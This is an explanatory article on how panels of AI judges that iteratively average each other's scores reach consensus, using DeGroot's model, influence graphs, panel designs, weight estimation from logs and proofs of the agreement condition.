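# When AI Judges That Average Each Other's Scores Reach a Shared Verdict

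## What peer averaging among AI judges is

Peer averaging is a procedure by which several AI judges arrive at one score for a piece of work, such as an essay, a summary, or another model's answer. A judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that gives the work a score or label and may revise it after seeing other judges' output. In each round of peer averaging, every judge sees the current scores of some of the others and changes its score to a weighted average of the scores it sees. Social psychologists described this arithmetic in the 1950s, but it is usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published "Reaching a Consensus" in 1974.

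Three judges, A, B and C, read the same answer and score it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). B sees both other scores, while A and C see B's score but not each other's. The table gives the share of each judge's next score that comes from each current score.

| Next score of | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

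In the first round the judges move as follows:

- A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78
- B: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.63
- C: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

All three judges update their scores at the same time, so B uses A's old score of 0.9, not the new 0.78. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 0.60 to 0.33. A second round gives 0.72, 0.64 and 0.54, and a third gives 0.69, 0.64 and 0.59. With more rounds, all three scores approach about 0.649. This is higher than 0.6, the plain mean of the first scores, because C, the harshest judge, has the least influence on the others.

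A judge's *score* is its current verdict as a number, from 0 to 1 unless another scale is named. The table is the *weight matrix*, W: the entry in row i and column j is the share of judge i's next score that comes from judge j. No entry is negative and each row sums to 1. The diagonal entries (0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 here) are the *own weights*, the share that each judge takes from its own current score. If x(t) stands for the column of scores after t rounds, one line describes the whole procedure:

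x(t+1) = W x(t)

Applying W again and again to the first scores therefore gives every later score, and x(t) equals the t-th power of W times x(0).

*Consensus* means that all the judges' scores converge to the same number, whatever scores they start with. Two judges who ignore each other may both happen to give one answer 0.7, but they may give the next answer 0.7 and 0.2 and stay there. That panel does not have consensus in the sense of the theorem, because it agreed on the first answer only by luck.

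### The influence graph and the condition for agreement

Whether a panel has consensus depends on which entries of W are positive, which is easier to see in a drawing than in a table. The *influence graph* has a dot for each judge and an arrow for each positive weight. Each arrow runs from the judge whose score is used to the judge that uses it. In the example, B gives A's score a weight of 0.3, so an arrow runs from A to B. Arrows also run from B to A, from B to C and from C to B, and each judge has a loop for the weight it gives its own score. No arrow joins A and C, but A's first score still affects C through B, one round after it affects B.

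Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a lecture for an MIT course on networks, instead draws the link from the listener to the judge who is heard. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, swap the matrix's rows and columns, so that the columns sum to 1. Either choice works, but mixing conventions can lead a reader to misjudge who influences whom. Suppose judges D and E start with different scores and never change them, while a third judge, F, averages the two. If arrows run from listener to heard, they lead from F to D and E, and a reader who assumes the opposite direction would take F for the source of the panel's opinion. F actually influences nobody, and D and E will never agree.

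A *spanning root* is a judge from which arrows lead, directly or through other judges, to every other judge. In the panel of A, B and C, all three are spanning roots. If a panel has a lead judge that uses no other judge's scores, and every other judge uses the lead judge's scores, only the lead judge is a spanning root. The *root group* is the set of all spanning roots.

**A panel agrees from every start exactly when it has a spanning root and its root group is aperiodic.** *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao, 2019) states this theorem in an equivalent form. "Aperiodic" means, roughly, that scores do not circulate inside the root group in lockstep. The section on the test for a shared verdict defines "period" exactly and gives the proof. A rule of thumb covers most panels. The root group is aperiodic if at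 least one judge in it keeps some own weight. A, B and C all do, so their panel passes.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. Two judges who ignore each other have no spanning root. If each instead adopts the other's score outright, both are spanning roots, but they swap 0.9 and 0.3 forever. This second failure is easy to overlook because the theorem is often stated with only the root condition, as Proskurnikov and colleagues do in their introduction before giving the full version. The shorter version holds when each judge gives its own score some weight, as most people would assume, but it fails under a protocol that tells each judge to adopt a peer's score.

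The theorem also requires W to be the same in every round. Proskurnikov and colleagues report that when the weights change between rounds, no known condition is both necessary and sufficient in general.

### From social power to expert committees

In "A Formal Theory of Social Power" (1956), the psychologist John R. P. French Jr. asked how the pattern of who can influence whom in a group affects the opinions its members end up with. The theory treated persuasion as a balance of forces. Another person's opinion pulls someone harder the further it is from their own, their resistance grows the further they move, and they settle where the two forces cancel. If the forces are equally strong, that point is halfway between the two opinions, or, when several people are pulling, the mean of their opinions and the person's own. Averaging thus follows from French's account of persuasion, which was itself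 a postulate. French also worked out that a group in which everybody influences everybody reaches the mean of its initial opinions in one step, while a group in which influence runs around a ring reaches the same mean only in the limit.

French's cases lacked a general criterion, which the mathematician Frank Harary supplied in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). Harary defined a "power subgroup" as a set of people who all influence one another, directly or through others, and whom nobody outside the set influences. If a group has exactly one power subgroup, everyone ends at that subgroup's common opinion, and the initial opinions of people outside it don't affect the result. That single power subgroup is the same as the root group. If there are two or more power subgroups, the whole group becomes unanimous only if they happen to reach the same opinion.

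Harary also noticed that the sums are the same as those for a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, and could therefore use theorems that probabilists had already proved. One of them rules out opinions that oscillate forever. The two judges who trade scores cannot occur in Harary's model, because every person in it keeps some part of their own opinion. Harary adds that opinions may approach each other without quite meeting, so the group needs a small threshold, fixed beforehand, below which it counts as agreed and stops.

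DeGroot started from a different problem, in which a committee must act on one probability distribution for some unknown quantity but each member has their own. He proposed that members revise their distributions by weighted averaging, with any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Members can therefore give their own distribution zero weight, which raises the question of whether opinions could cycle periodically instead of settling. The philosopher Keith Lehrer arrived at the same model independently in 1976, also as a route to rational agreement among experts. In *Social positions in influence networks*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) call it "the consensus model of French, Harary, and DeGroot" and treat it as the extreme case of a wider model in which people also feel a lasting pull toward their first opinions.

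French used the equation to describe how people influence each other, and DeGroot used it to recommend what a committee might do. It has both uses with AI judges too.

### Why AI evaluation turned to panels

Developers use AI judges because people cannot read every output. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records and gave each result four scores. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, far too many for the study's expert doctors to do themselves.

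A single AI judge is noisy, however. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, fifty times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority, and on one question 56% did. The answers were chosen to be close in quality, and both models are small and now old, so these rates are likely higher than usual. But newer set-ups still have the problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, with nothing changed. The total score moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Such noise largely cancels out over a whole benchmark, but not in a verdict on a single answer.

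Bias is harder to deal with, because asking one judge repeatedly makes its score steadier but no more accurate (Sunkavalli, 2026). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found that they are sensitive to the order of two answers, prefer wordier versions of the same content and tend to favour their own output. Judges also differ in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 AI judges mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks.

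A panel uses different models because they may err in different directions. In the simplest kind of panel, the judges don't discuss their scores. In the diagnosis comparison, three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored every output without seeing one another's scores, and the researchers took the mean. This is peer averaging with one round and a weight matrix whose every entry is one third, and it would give the answer in the example 0.6. The diagnosis jury was also consistently stricter than the doctors. No number of averaging rounds can correct that, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it.

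Panels that discuss have a more ambitious aim, that each judge will notice what it missed when it reads the others' reasons. They use a technique called multi-agent debate, in which several language models exchange answers and revise them. Researchers had found that this can improve the models' answers to mathematical and factual questions, and others then applied it to judging.

### Averaging scores and exchanging arguments

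Judges on a discussing panel usually exchange both scores and reasons. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up a strict and a lenient judge, showed each the other's last score and written rationale, and let both revise for four rounds. They also ran a version that removed every number from the messages and left only the reasons. Hiding the numbers widened the gap between the judges on average, which suggests that the scores themselves help bring judges together.

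DeGroot's theorem is about the scores only, not the arguments behind them. In the equation, B gives C's 0.3 a weight of 0.2 whether C has found a fatal error in the answer or has misread the question. But if C points out that the answer cites a court case that does not exist, A and B may lower their scores to 0.1, below every score the panel gave at the start. Averaging with non-negative weights cannot produce that change, which may well be the best thing a discussion can do.

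Averaging also returns a judge's own score to it as if it were someone else's view. In the second round of the example, B's score of 0.63 already contains 0.27 that came from A, so when A takes 40% of B's score, it takes back 12% of its own first score. An ideal reasoner would discount this repetition, but an averaging judge does not. Wolitzky says the model's agents are not good Bayesians, meaning that they do not update as the rules of probability require. The lecture's defence is that averaging may be a rough stand-in for reasoning that is too complicated to carry out, or may describe something that is not quite a belief, such as a taste. The second description fits a score for an essay's style rather well, but not a score for whether a proof is correct.

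How far the theorem applies to a panel depends on whether a program or the judges themselves do the averaging. If the judges only supply first scores and a program computes the rest, the theorem holds as a matter of arithmetic, and the designer can choose W freely. If each judge reads the others' scores in its prompt and writes a new one, W is a hypothesis about how the model behaves, and the theorem applies only if the model does average. Yazici and colleagues tested this hypothesis on models that exchanged text, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested it on models that stated probabilities.

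## Turning a judging protocol into an influence graph

The influence graph records which weights are above zero, not how large they are, so a designer can draw it before running the panel. All it takes is the code that assembles the judges' prompts. For each participant, in each round, write down:

1. whose output enters its prompt, and from which round;
2. whether its own last score enters the prompt;
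3. whether it may change its score.

In the influence graph, each participant is a dot, with an arrow leading to it from every participant whose output it reads. A participant that sees its own last score also has a loop. If a participant may not change its score, its only incoming arrow is a loop, even if it reads everything the others write. A spanning root is a dot from which the arrows lead, directly or through other dots, to everyone else. The roots can be found by following the arrows from each dot in turn and checking whether they reach all the others. If one participant's score is fixed, only that participant can be a root, because no other dot has a path to it. A panel with two fixed scores therefore has no root.

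The loops are easy to get wrong because a language model has no record of its last score unless the program puts it in the next prompt. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five models discuss a made-up person called Noah for 20 rounds. Each prompt after the first round contained the instructions, the model's own previous message and the others' current ones, so every model gets a loop. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, instead show every judge the whole debate so far. The equation x(t+1) = W x(t) uses only the current scores, so the graph of such a panel is an approximation that is more accurate the more the judges disregard older scores.

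A graph drawn from the judges' prompts shows who could influence whom. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the exposure graph and distinguishes it from the graph of realised influence, which has an arrow only where one agent's belief actually affects another's. Every realised arrow is also an exposure arrow, since a judge cannot respond to a score it never sees. So if the exposure graph has no spanning root, the realised graph has none either, whichever models serve as judges. But a spanning root in the exposure graph may not be one in the realised graph, because a judge along the path may ignore what it reads. In the paper's software, each agent sees only the smallest set of peers that together carry 90% of its computed weight, so a peer on the official list may never appear in the prompt. Logged prompts are therefore a safer basis for the graph than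 a design document.

### Common panel designs

The table applies the procedure to seven designs. The last column assumes that the judges average with fixed weights and that every arrow represents actual influence.

| Design | Spanning roots | Agrees from every start? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | All judges | Yes, though a panel of two needs some own weight |
| One-way ring, each judge reading one neighbour | All judges | Yes, if at least one judge has some own weight |
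| Chair who hears all members and whom all hear | Chair and members | Yes, if at least one of them has some own weight |
| One fixed reference grader whom all hear | The reference grader | Yes, on its score |
| Two or more critics with fixed scores, and judges who hear them | None | No |
| Fixed speaking order, each judge reading only earlier speakers | The first speaker | Yes, on its score |
| Two debaters with assigned sides, and a judge | None | No |

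Own weight matters in the ring because without it the scores keep circulating and never settle. A chair and its members could likewise keep swapping scores back and forth. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) writes the chair design as two equations. Each member's next score mixes its current score with the chair's, and the chair's next score mixes its current score with a weighted average of the members'. Although the members never read one another's scores, every member is a root because its score reaches the others through the chair in two rounds.

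In one version of *ChatEval* (2023), a system in which several language models discuss and evaluate a text, an extra model summarises the discussion after each round and the program adds the summary to every judge's history. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) uses the same arrangement. A summariser with no score of its own only passes on other judges' scores, so it isn't a chair, even if it looks like one, and it doesn't need a dot. The arrows run from those judges to the judges who read the summary. But if the judges read only the summary, and it leaves out judge C, then C has no arrows to the others for that round.

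When the panel includes a fixed reference score, such as a human mark or a stronger model's score, the other judges' first scores stop affecting the result in the long run. If each judge gives the reference a weight of 0.2 and its own current score the remaining 0.8, the gap between its score and the reference shrinks by a fifth every round. That may suit a designer who wants to calibrate a panel, but it's a poor way to collect second opinions.

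Critics are harder to model because many of them write comments but give no score. If a critic's remarks stay the same from round to round, we can reasonably treat it as a fixed source with the score its remarks imply. A panel with two such critics who disagree has no root. A critic that adjusts its remarks after reading the judges' new scores is an ordinary participant, with arrows leading into it.

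A participant can change the graph without being part of it. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested a protocol in which an outside model ranks three debaters and silences the lowest-ranked one in the next round. The outside model gives no forecast, so it gets no dot, but it removes a debater's arrows for a round. W therefore changes between rounds, and the theorem for a fixed W does not cover the panel.

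### Two debaters before a judge

The word "debate" covers two very different graphs. In the debate used by Hu and colleagues, all the judges may revise their verdicts, and every judge is a root. The program stops once they all agree, or takes a majority vote if they still disagree after the last round allowed. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, by Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), compares two answers by giving each an advocate. In the multi-round version, the advocates refine their arguments using a judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument, but nothing they receive can change the verdict they argue for.

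A score of 1 means that the first answer is better, and 0 means that the second is. One advocate stays at 1 and the other at 0, so each is a *closed group* (Harary's "power subgroup") with a single member. Like D, E and F earlier, the panel has two fixed sources and a listener, so it has no spanning root.

The judge can still settle. Suppose it takes 0.4 of its next score from itself, 0.4 from the first advocate and 0.2 from the second. Starting at 0.3, it moves to 0.52, then 0.61, then 0.64, and it stops moving at the score s that solves

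s = 0.4 s + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0

which is 2/3. The judge's starting score has dropped out, and only the ratio of the two outside weights is left. The three participants remain at 1, 2/3 and 0 for as long as the program runs.

With several judges the same reasoning gives a matrix formula, which Abedini and colleagues take from Friedkin and Johnsen's work:

final judges' scores = (I − W_J)⁻¹ W_D × debaters' scores

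W_J holds the weights that the judges give themselves and each other, W_D holds the weights they give the debaters, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists if every judge hears a debater, directly or through other judges. Adding judges doesn't bring agreement, even among the judges. For example, one judge might average the second judge's score with that of the advocate at 1, while the second judge averages the first judge's score with that of the advocate at 0. Their scores end at 2/3 and 1/3, although the judges read each other's scores in every round.

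A program that runs such a debate until everyone agrees will therefore never stop. Harrasse and colleagues use a jury of models instead of waiting for agreement. Each juror reads the transcript and scores the two answers independently. The majority decides, and the judge's total score breaks ties.

### Judges who speak one after another

*ChatEval* also lets the designer have judges write at the same time or in a set order, where each reads what earlier speakers have said. The equation x(t+1) = W x(t) describes judges who write at the same time. Having them take turns instead can change both the graph and the verdict.

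The two judges who copy each other, A starting at 0.9 and B at 0.3, swap scores forever if they update at the same time. If A updates first, A copies B's 0.3, and B then copies A's new score, which is also 0.3. They agree on B's initial score after one round. If B updates first, they agree on 0.9.

We draw the graph for a fixed speaking order by tracing each new score back to the scores at the start of the round. If A speaks first, both new scores come from B's starting score. The graph therefore has an arrow from B to A, a loop on B, and no arrows leaving A, which makes B the only root.

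Milder averaging gives a milder version of the same effect. In the example panel of A, B and C, B takes 0.3 of its next score from A. If A has already revised, what B reads is 0.6 of A's old score plus 0.4 of B's own, so B's new score becomes

0.3 × (0.6 A + 0.4 B) + 0.5 B + 0.2 C = 0.18 A + 0.62 B + 0.2 C

A's share of B's next score has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18. The panel ended at 0.649 with simultaneous revision, but it ends at 0.609 in the order A, B, C and at 0.700 in the order C, B, A. Going first reduces a judge's influence here, because it revises its first score before any other judge reads it. Every judge in this panel gives some weight to its own score, so the speaking order changes the verdict but not the set of roots.

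All of this assumes that each judge scores the answer alone before the discussion starts. Without that step, the first speaker gains influence because the others read its verdict before forming their own. One protocol in Zargari Marandi's study shows each speaker only what others have said in the current round. Under a fixed order, the first speaker would see no one else's comments and would be the only root. The study shuffles the order, which spreads the advantage among the judges but again makes W change from round to round.

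### Estimating the weights from logs

The drawing does not determine the sizes of the weights. A designer can set them in the prompt, for instance by telling a judge to rely 80% on its own view. But when Yazici and colleagues wrote own weights of 80% and 60% into system prompts, the final opinions missed DeGroot's predicted consensus by an average error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer can also ask participants for their weights. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) recounts how Friedkin and Johnsen had people divide chips among those they had talked with. Both prompted and reported weights are claims about behaviour, which the designer can check against the logs.

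The model is easiest to fit when written in terms of movement:

x_i(t+1) − x_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij × (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + error

Judge i's move is the sum of its distances to the peers it saw, each multiplied by that peer's weight. With a single peer, the *realised weight* is how far the judge moved toward the peer divided by the starting distance between them. A judge at 0.6 that sees 0.9 and moves to 0.69 has a realised weight of 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3. With several peers, we can estimate the weights by regressing each judge's next score on its own last score and the scores it saw, using least squares and requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also set a weight to zero wherever no message could have reached the agent, and pool many discussions in one fit. The fit is a quadratic program, which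 standard software can solve.

In the movement equation, a round in which the judges already agree gives no information about the weights, because every distance is zero and any set of weights fits equally well. *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (Liell-Cock, Manchester and Shi, 2020) proves that an observer can recover all the weights from one discussion as long as no agent's path is a linear combination of the others'. In its example, three agents also keep a lasting pull toward their first opinions, and five rounds of exact scores are enough. The method is sensitive to rounding, though. The first agent's moves between those rounds shrink from 0.08 to 0.02, 0.008 and 0.005, and its true shares for the three agents' opinions are 0, 0.2 and 0.2. When the scores are rounded to two decimals, the same calculation gives 4, −3 and −0.5. Requiring non-negative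 weights would rule out that answer but would not restore the information lost to rounding.

Logging many items for a round or two is better than logging one item for twenty rounds. The starting scores must vary across items, and separately for each judge. If two peers always give the same score, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Showing a judge randomly chosen, made-up peer scores provides both kinds of variation. Logging only the first and last scores is not enough. If the panel reaches consensus, those logs can show how much each first score counted toward the final one, but many different weight matrices give the same shares. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) treats estimation from these logs as a separate problem from estimation with every round observed.

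A zero in a table of fitted weights is weak evidence that one model ignores another. When He and colleagues fitted weights to one 20-round discussion among five different models, DeepSeek V3 had a weight of 0.76 on Qwen2.5, 0.24 on Mistral Large, and zero on itself and the other two. In a second discussion, where the prompts also included each model's first opinion, its weights were 0.66 on Mistral Large, 0.34 on itself, and zero on Qwen2.5. The different prompt may explain the change. But a fit with non-negative weights often puts all the weight on one of two similar peers and none on the other, and a single discussion provides little data to distinguish them. That is too little evidence to justify deleting an arrow from the graph, which could also leave the graph without a spanning root.

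A simpler model is often good enough. Probine and colleagues compared a full matrix for 30 agents with a version in which every agent has the same own weight and the same peer weight. The full matrix fitted the training discussions better. On new discussions, one measure of error went from 0.616 to 0.613 for agents running Gemma 3 and from 0.827 to 0.862 for agents running Llama 3.1. A panel of three judges has far fewer weights to estimate, but separate weights are still worth keeping only if they predict discussions that weren't used to fit them.

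Judges also change their scores for reasons unrelated to their peers. They may reread the answer, give a noisy second score, or drift toward a score the model tends to give. If a regression has no term for that drift, some of it will be wrongly attributed to the peers. A control run, in which each judge rescores the same items without seeing the other judges' scores, addresses this problem. Zargari Marandi included such a control and found that showing three small models each other's forecasts from the previous round reduced their disagreement by only 0.034 more than showing them nothing, on a 0-to-1 measure. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the panel's exposure graph had an arrow between every pair of models.

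## The test for a shared verdict

The influence graph alone determines whether a panel's judges will end on a single score whatever scores they start with. The theorem that shows this relies on exact definitions of closed group, spanning arborescence and period.

The judges in a *closed group* all influence one another, directly or through others, and use no scores from outside it. Every judge is either in a closed group or influenced by one. To prove this, we list for each judge everyone whose score can reach it, including itself. Starting with any judge, we pick the judge on its list whose own list is shortest. Everyone on this shortest list has a list contained in it, and none of those lists can be shorter, so they are all identical. The judges on the shortest list therefore all influence one another, and no score from outside reaches them.

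A panel therefore has a spanning root exactly when it has exactly one closed group. If there is only one, every other judge is downstream of it, so its members are the spanning roots and together form the root group. If there are two or more, no judge can reach them all, so the panel has no spanning root.

A *spanning arborescence* is a set of arrows that leads from one root to every other judge by exactly one path. Any panel with a spanning root has one, which we can find by keeping a single arrow into each of the other judges, the one by which the root's influence first arrives, and dropping the rest.

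A *cycle* is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting judge, and its length is the number of arrows. The *period* of a group is the greatest common divisor of its cycle lengths, and a group with period 1 is *aperiodic*. A group with cycles of lengths 2 and 4 has period 2, while one with cycles of lengths 2 and 3 is aperiodic. A judge that gives its own score some weight has a loop, which is a cycle of length 1, so one such judge is enough to make its group aperiodic, though the example with lengths 2 and 3 shows that a loop isn't required.

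For a fixed weight matrix W, the judges reach consensus from every set of starting scores if and only if the influence graph has a spanning arborescence and the root group has period 1.

The members of DeGroot's committee averaged probability distributions, but DeGroot (1974) notes that the model also applies when each opinion is a single number, as a judge's score is. DeGroot's conditions for agreement concern the matrix of weights, W. Abramson gives two of them in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first is that the powers of W must tend to a matrix whose rows are all the same. The second, which is easier to check, is that the group will agree if some power of W has a column with no zeros. Abramson explains this as meaning that, at some iteration, all the other assessors give positive weight to one assessor.

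Abramson calls the condition on the limit necessary and sufficient for a consensus. It's necessary only for consensus from every set of starting scores, since a panel that fails the condition can still happen to agree from some of them. The usual reference for necessity is Roger Berger's *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reaching a Consensus Using DeGroot's Method* (1981).

### Four forms of one condition

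The condition has four common forms, and a panel that meets any one of them meets them all:

- Graph form: the panel has exactly one closed group, and that group has period 1.
- Column form: some power of W has a column with no zeros.
- Limit form: as t grows, all rows of W^t tend to the same vector, π.
- Eigenvalue form: 1 is a simple eigenvalue of W, and every other eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1.

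The powers of W connect the forms. The entry of W^t in row i and column j is the share of judge i's score after t rounds that comes from judge j's first score. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that this entry is positive exactly when some route of t arrows leads from j to i. In the panel of A, B and C, judge A gives C no weight, so the entry of W in row A and column C is 0. The same entry of W² is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, because C's first score reaches A through B in two rounds.

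The limit form of the test is that the rows of W^t become identical as t grows, which is equivalent to the panel reaching consensus from every set of first scores. If judge j starts at 1 and everyone else at 0, the scores after t rounds are column j of W^t. A panel that always reaches consensus must therefore have each column tend to a single repeated number, so the rows become identical. Conversely, if the rows become identical, every judge ends up with the same weighted average of the first scores, whatever those scores were.

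The column form follows quickly. The entries of π sum to 1, so at least one of them, say judge j's, is positive. Every entry of column j approaches that number, so from some round on the column has no zeros. Wu, Luo and Huang (2011) prove necessity this way in *Characterizing the process of reaching consensus for social systems*. They call a judge with a full column a "communicator". In the example panel, B is a communicator after one round, and A and C become communicators after two.

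To get from the column form to the graph form, suppose that column j of W^m has no zeros. Then j reaches every judge in exactly m arrows, so j is a spanning root. Column j of W^(m + 1) has no zeros either, because each of its entries is a weighted average of the positive entries in column j of W^m. So j has one round trip of m arrows and another of m + 1. The period of the root group divides the length of every round trip, so it divides both m and m + 1 and must be 1.

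The converse uses some number theory. Take any judge j in an aperiodic root group. Two round trips from j, taken one after the other, form a round trip whose length is the sum of theirs. When a set of whole numbers has greatest common divisor 1, sums of its members produce every whole number from some point on. For example, 3 and 5 produce every number from 8 upward. So j has round trips of every sufficiently large length. If judge i is d arrows away, a route of exactly m arrows can make a round trip of m − d arrows and then follow the d arrows to i. A large enough m works for all the judges at once, so column j of W^m is full.

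The graph condition can also be stated in terms of a Markov chain. A token starts on a judge and traces where that judge's score came from, moving from judge i to judge j with probability equal to i's weight on j. The token moves against the arrows of the influence graph, so it ends up in a closed group and stays there. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the condition that all recurrent states communicate with each other and are aperiodic. The recurrent states are the judges in closed groups, and they all communicate only if there is one such group. The condition does not involve judges outside that group.

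### Reading the eigenvalues

An eigenvalue of W is a number λ for which a round of averaging multiplies some set of scores v, not all zero, by λ, so that W v = λ v. Every W has the eigenvalue 1, because judges who all hold the same score keep it after averaging. "Simple" means that this eigenvalue occurs only once.

Suppose the limit form holds, and let v be an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ. After t rounds, v becomes λ^t v, which must tend to equal scores for everybody. If λ has absolute value 1 but isn't 1, λ^t never settles, so W can have no such eigenvalue. If λ is 1, v never changes, so it must already consist of equal scores. The eigenvalue 1 therefore has only one independent eigenvector. For matrices of this kind, a repeated eigenvalue of 1 would have at least two, so 1 is not repeated. Conversely, suppose 1 is not repeated and every other eigenvalue has absolute value below 1.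 The contributions of those other eigenvalues to W^t fade as t grows, leaving only equal scores.

Each half of the eigenvalue form matches one half of the graph form, so a failing panel's eigenvalues also show why it fails. *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (Agaev and Chebotarev, 2011) shows that the eigenvalue 1 occurs once for each closed group. Proskurnikov and Tempo cite a result that a closed group of period h has h eigenvalues of absolute value 1, spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane.

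| Panel | Eigenvalues of W | Closed groups | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C from the example | 1, 0.545, 0.055 | One, with period 1 | Yes |
| Two judges who ignore each other | 1, 1 | Two, each with period 1 | No |
| Two judges who copy each other | 1, −1 | One, with period 2 | No |

Eigenvalues are less convenient as a yes-or-no test because a computer returns them with rounding error. If two judges give each other a weight of 0.0001, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9998. Both round to 1.000 at three decimals, which would wrongly suggest that the panel has two closed groups. The panel has only one, so the judges will agree, but only after thousands of rounds. The graph test avoids this error because it uses only whole numbers.

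### Why a panel that fails cannot agree

A panel with no spanning root has at least two closed groups. Suppose every judge in one of them starts at 0 and every judge in another starts at 1. Each of these judges averages only scores from its own group, which are all equal, so the two groups stay at 0 and 1 forever, whatever the remaining judges do.

*Consensus*, a textbook chapter on networked agents, argues from the same starting point that no distributed rule can help, because no information passes between the groups. This is true except for rules that draw every judge toward a number fixed in advance, such as 0.5. Such a rule would bring the judges together without any messages, but their verdict would have nothing to do with the work. For all other rules, the obstacle is the graph rather than the averaging, so more rounds, larger weights or better-written reasons won't remove it while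 the arrows stay the same.

A root group can also have a period h of 2 or more. In that case, we can pick a member r and sort the members into h classes by the number of arrows on a route from r, keeping only the remainder after division by h. All routes from r to the same judge give the same remainder, because adding the same return route to any two of them makes two round trips, and h divides the length of both. The classes form a ring, and each judge averages scores only from judges in the class before its own.

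If one class starts at 1 and the rest of the group starts at 0, the 1 moves to the next class each round, returns to its starting class after h rounds and goes around again. The two judges who copy each other are the smallest case, with h = 2 and one judge in each class. Proskurnikov and colleagues point out that a periodic root group oscillates from almost every set of starting scores.

### Why a panel that passes must agree

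The proof that the condition is sufficient follows the *range*, the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose that over m rounds every judge takes a share of at least δ from the same judge, c. In other words, no entry in column c of W^m is below δ. Every judge's new score then has the form

δ × (c's old score) + (1 − δ) × (a weighted average of the old scores)

The part with δ is the same number for everyone. The weighted average differs from judge to judge, but it always lies between the lowest and highest old scores. Two new scores can therefore differ by at most 1 − δ times the old range:

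new range ≤ (1 − δ) × old range

The same argument applies to each later block of m rounds. After k blocks, the range is at most (1 − δ)^k times its starting value, which tends to zero as k grows. The scores also can't drift off together as the range shrinks. An average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it, so the highest score never rises and the lowest never falls. The two therefore converge to the same number, and so does every judge's score, since it lies between them.

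In the example panel, A, B and C take shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 from B. The smallest share is 0.4, so δ = 0.4 with m = 1. The range must therefore fall from 0.6 to at most (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36 in the first round, and it falls to 0.33.

Wu and colleagues add up the smallest entry in every column of W^m, instead of using only one column. The sum can replace δ because all the judges have that much of their mixture in common. In the example, this doesn't improve the one-round bound, because columns A and C each contain a zero. Over two rounds, the smallest entries are 0.15, 0.44 and 0.08, which sum to 0.67, so the range is at most 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.198. The actual range is 0.18. With column B alone, the best guarantee is 0.216, from applying the one-round bound twice.

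For some panels, m must be larger than 1. Take a one-way ring in which B copies A, C copies B, and A averages its own score with C's. No column of W is full, so the range may not shrink in the first round. If A and C start at 1 and B starts at 0, the scores after one round are 1 for A and B and 0 for C, and the range is still 1. In W², however, A's column is full, with entries of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so every two rounds remove at least a quarter of the range. From this start, the first two rounds remove half of it.

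A panel can pass the test even if its scores move no closer together after one round. The proof requires only that at least one judge's score reach all the others after the same number of rounds. The judges don't all have to give weight to their own scores, communicate in both directions or have equal influence.

### Running the test on a graph

The check starts from the list of arrows, loops included.

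1. Find the strongly connected components. These are the largest sets of judges in which everyone can reach everyone else. Tarjan's algorithm finds them all in one pass over the graph, and most graph software includes it.
2. Count the components that no arrow enters from outside. These are the closed groups. If there is more than one, the panel fails and the test is over.
3. If there is exactly one, choose any judge r in it and give each member a level, which is the number of arrows on the shortest route from r.
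4. For every arrow inside the group, from u to v, compute level(u) + 1 − level(v). The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. The panel passes if it is 1.

The formula with levels gives the period without listing every cycle, which matters because a graph may have an enormous number of them. For each arrow from u to v, it uses the number level(u) + 1 − level(v). Around any cycle, the levels cancel and leave a 1 for each arrow, so the numbers add up to the cycle's length. Any common divisor of the numbers therefore divides the length of every cycle. The period also divides each number, because level(u) + 1 and level(v) are the lengths of two routes from r to v, and two such lengths can differ only by a multiple of the period.

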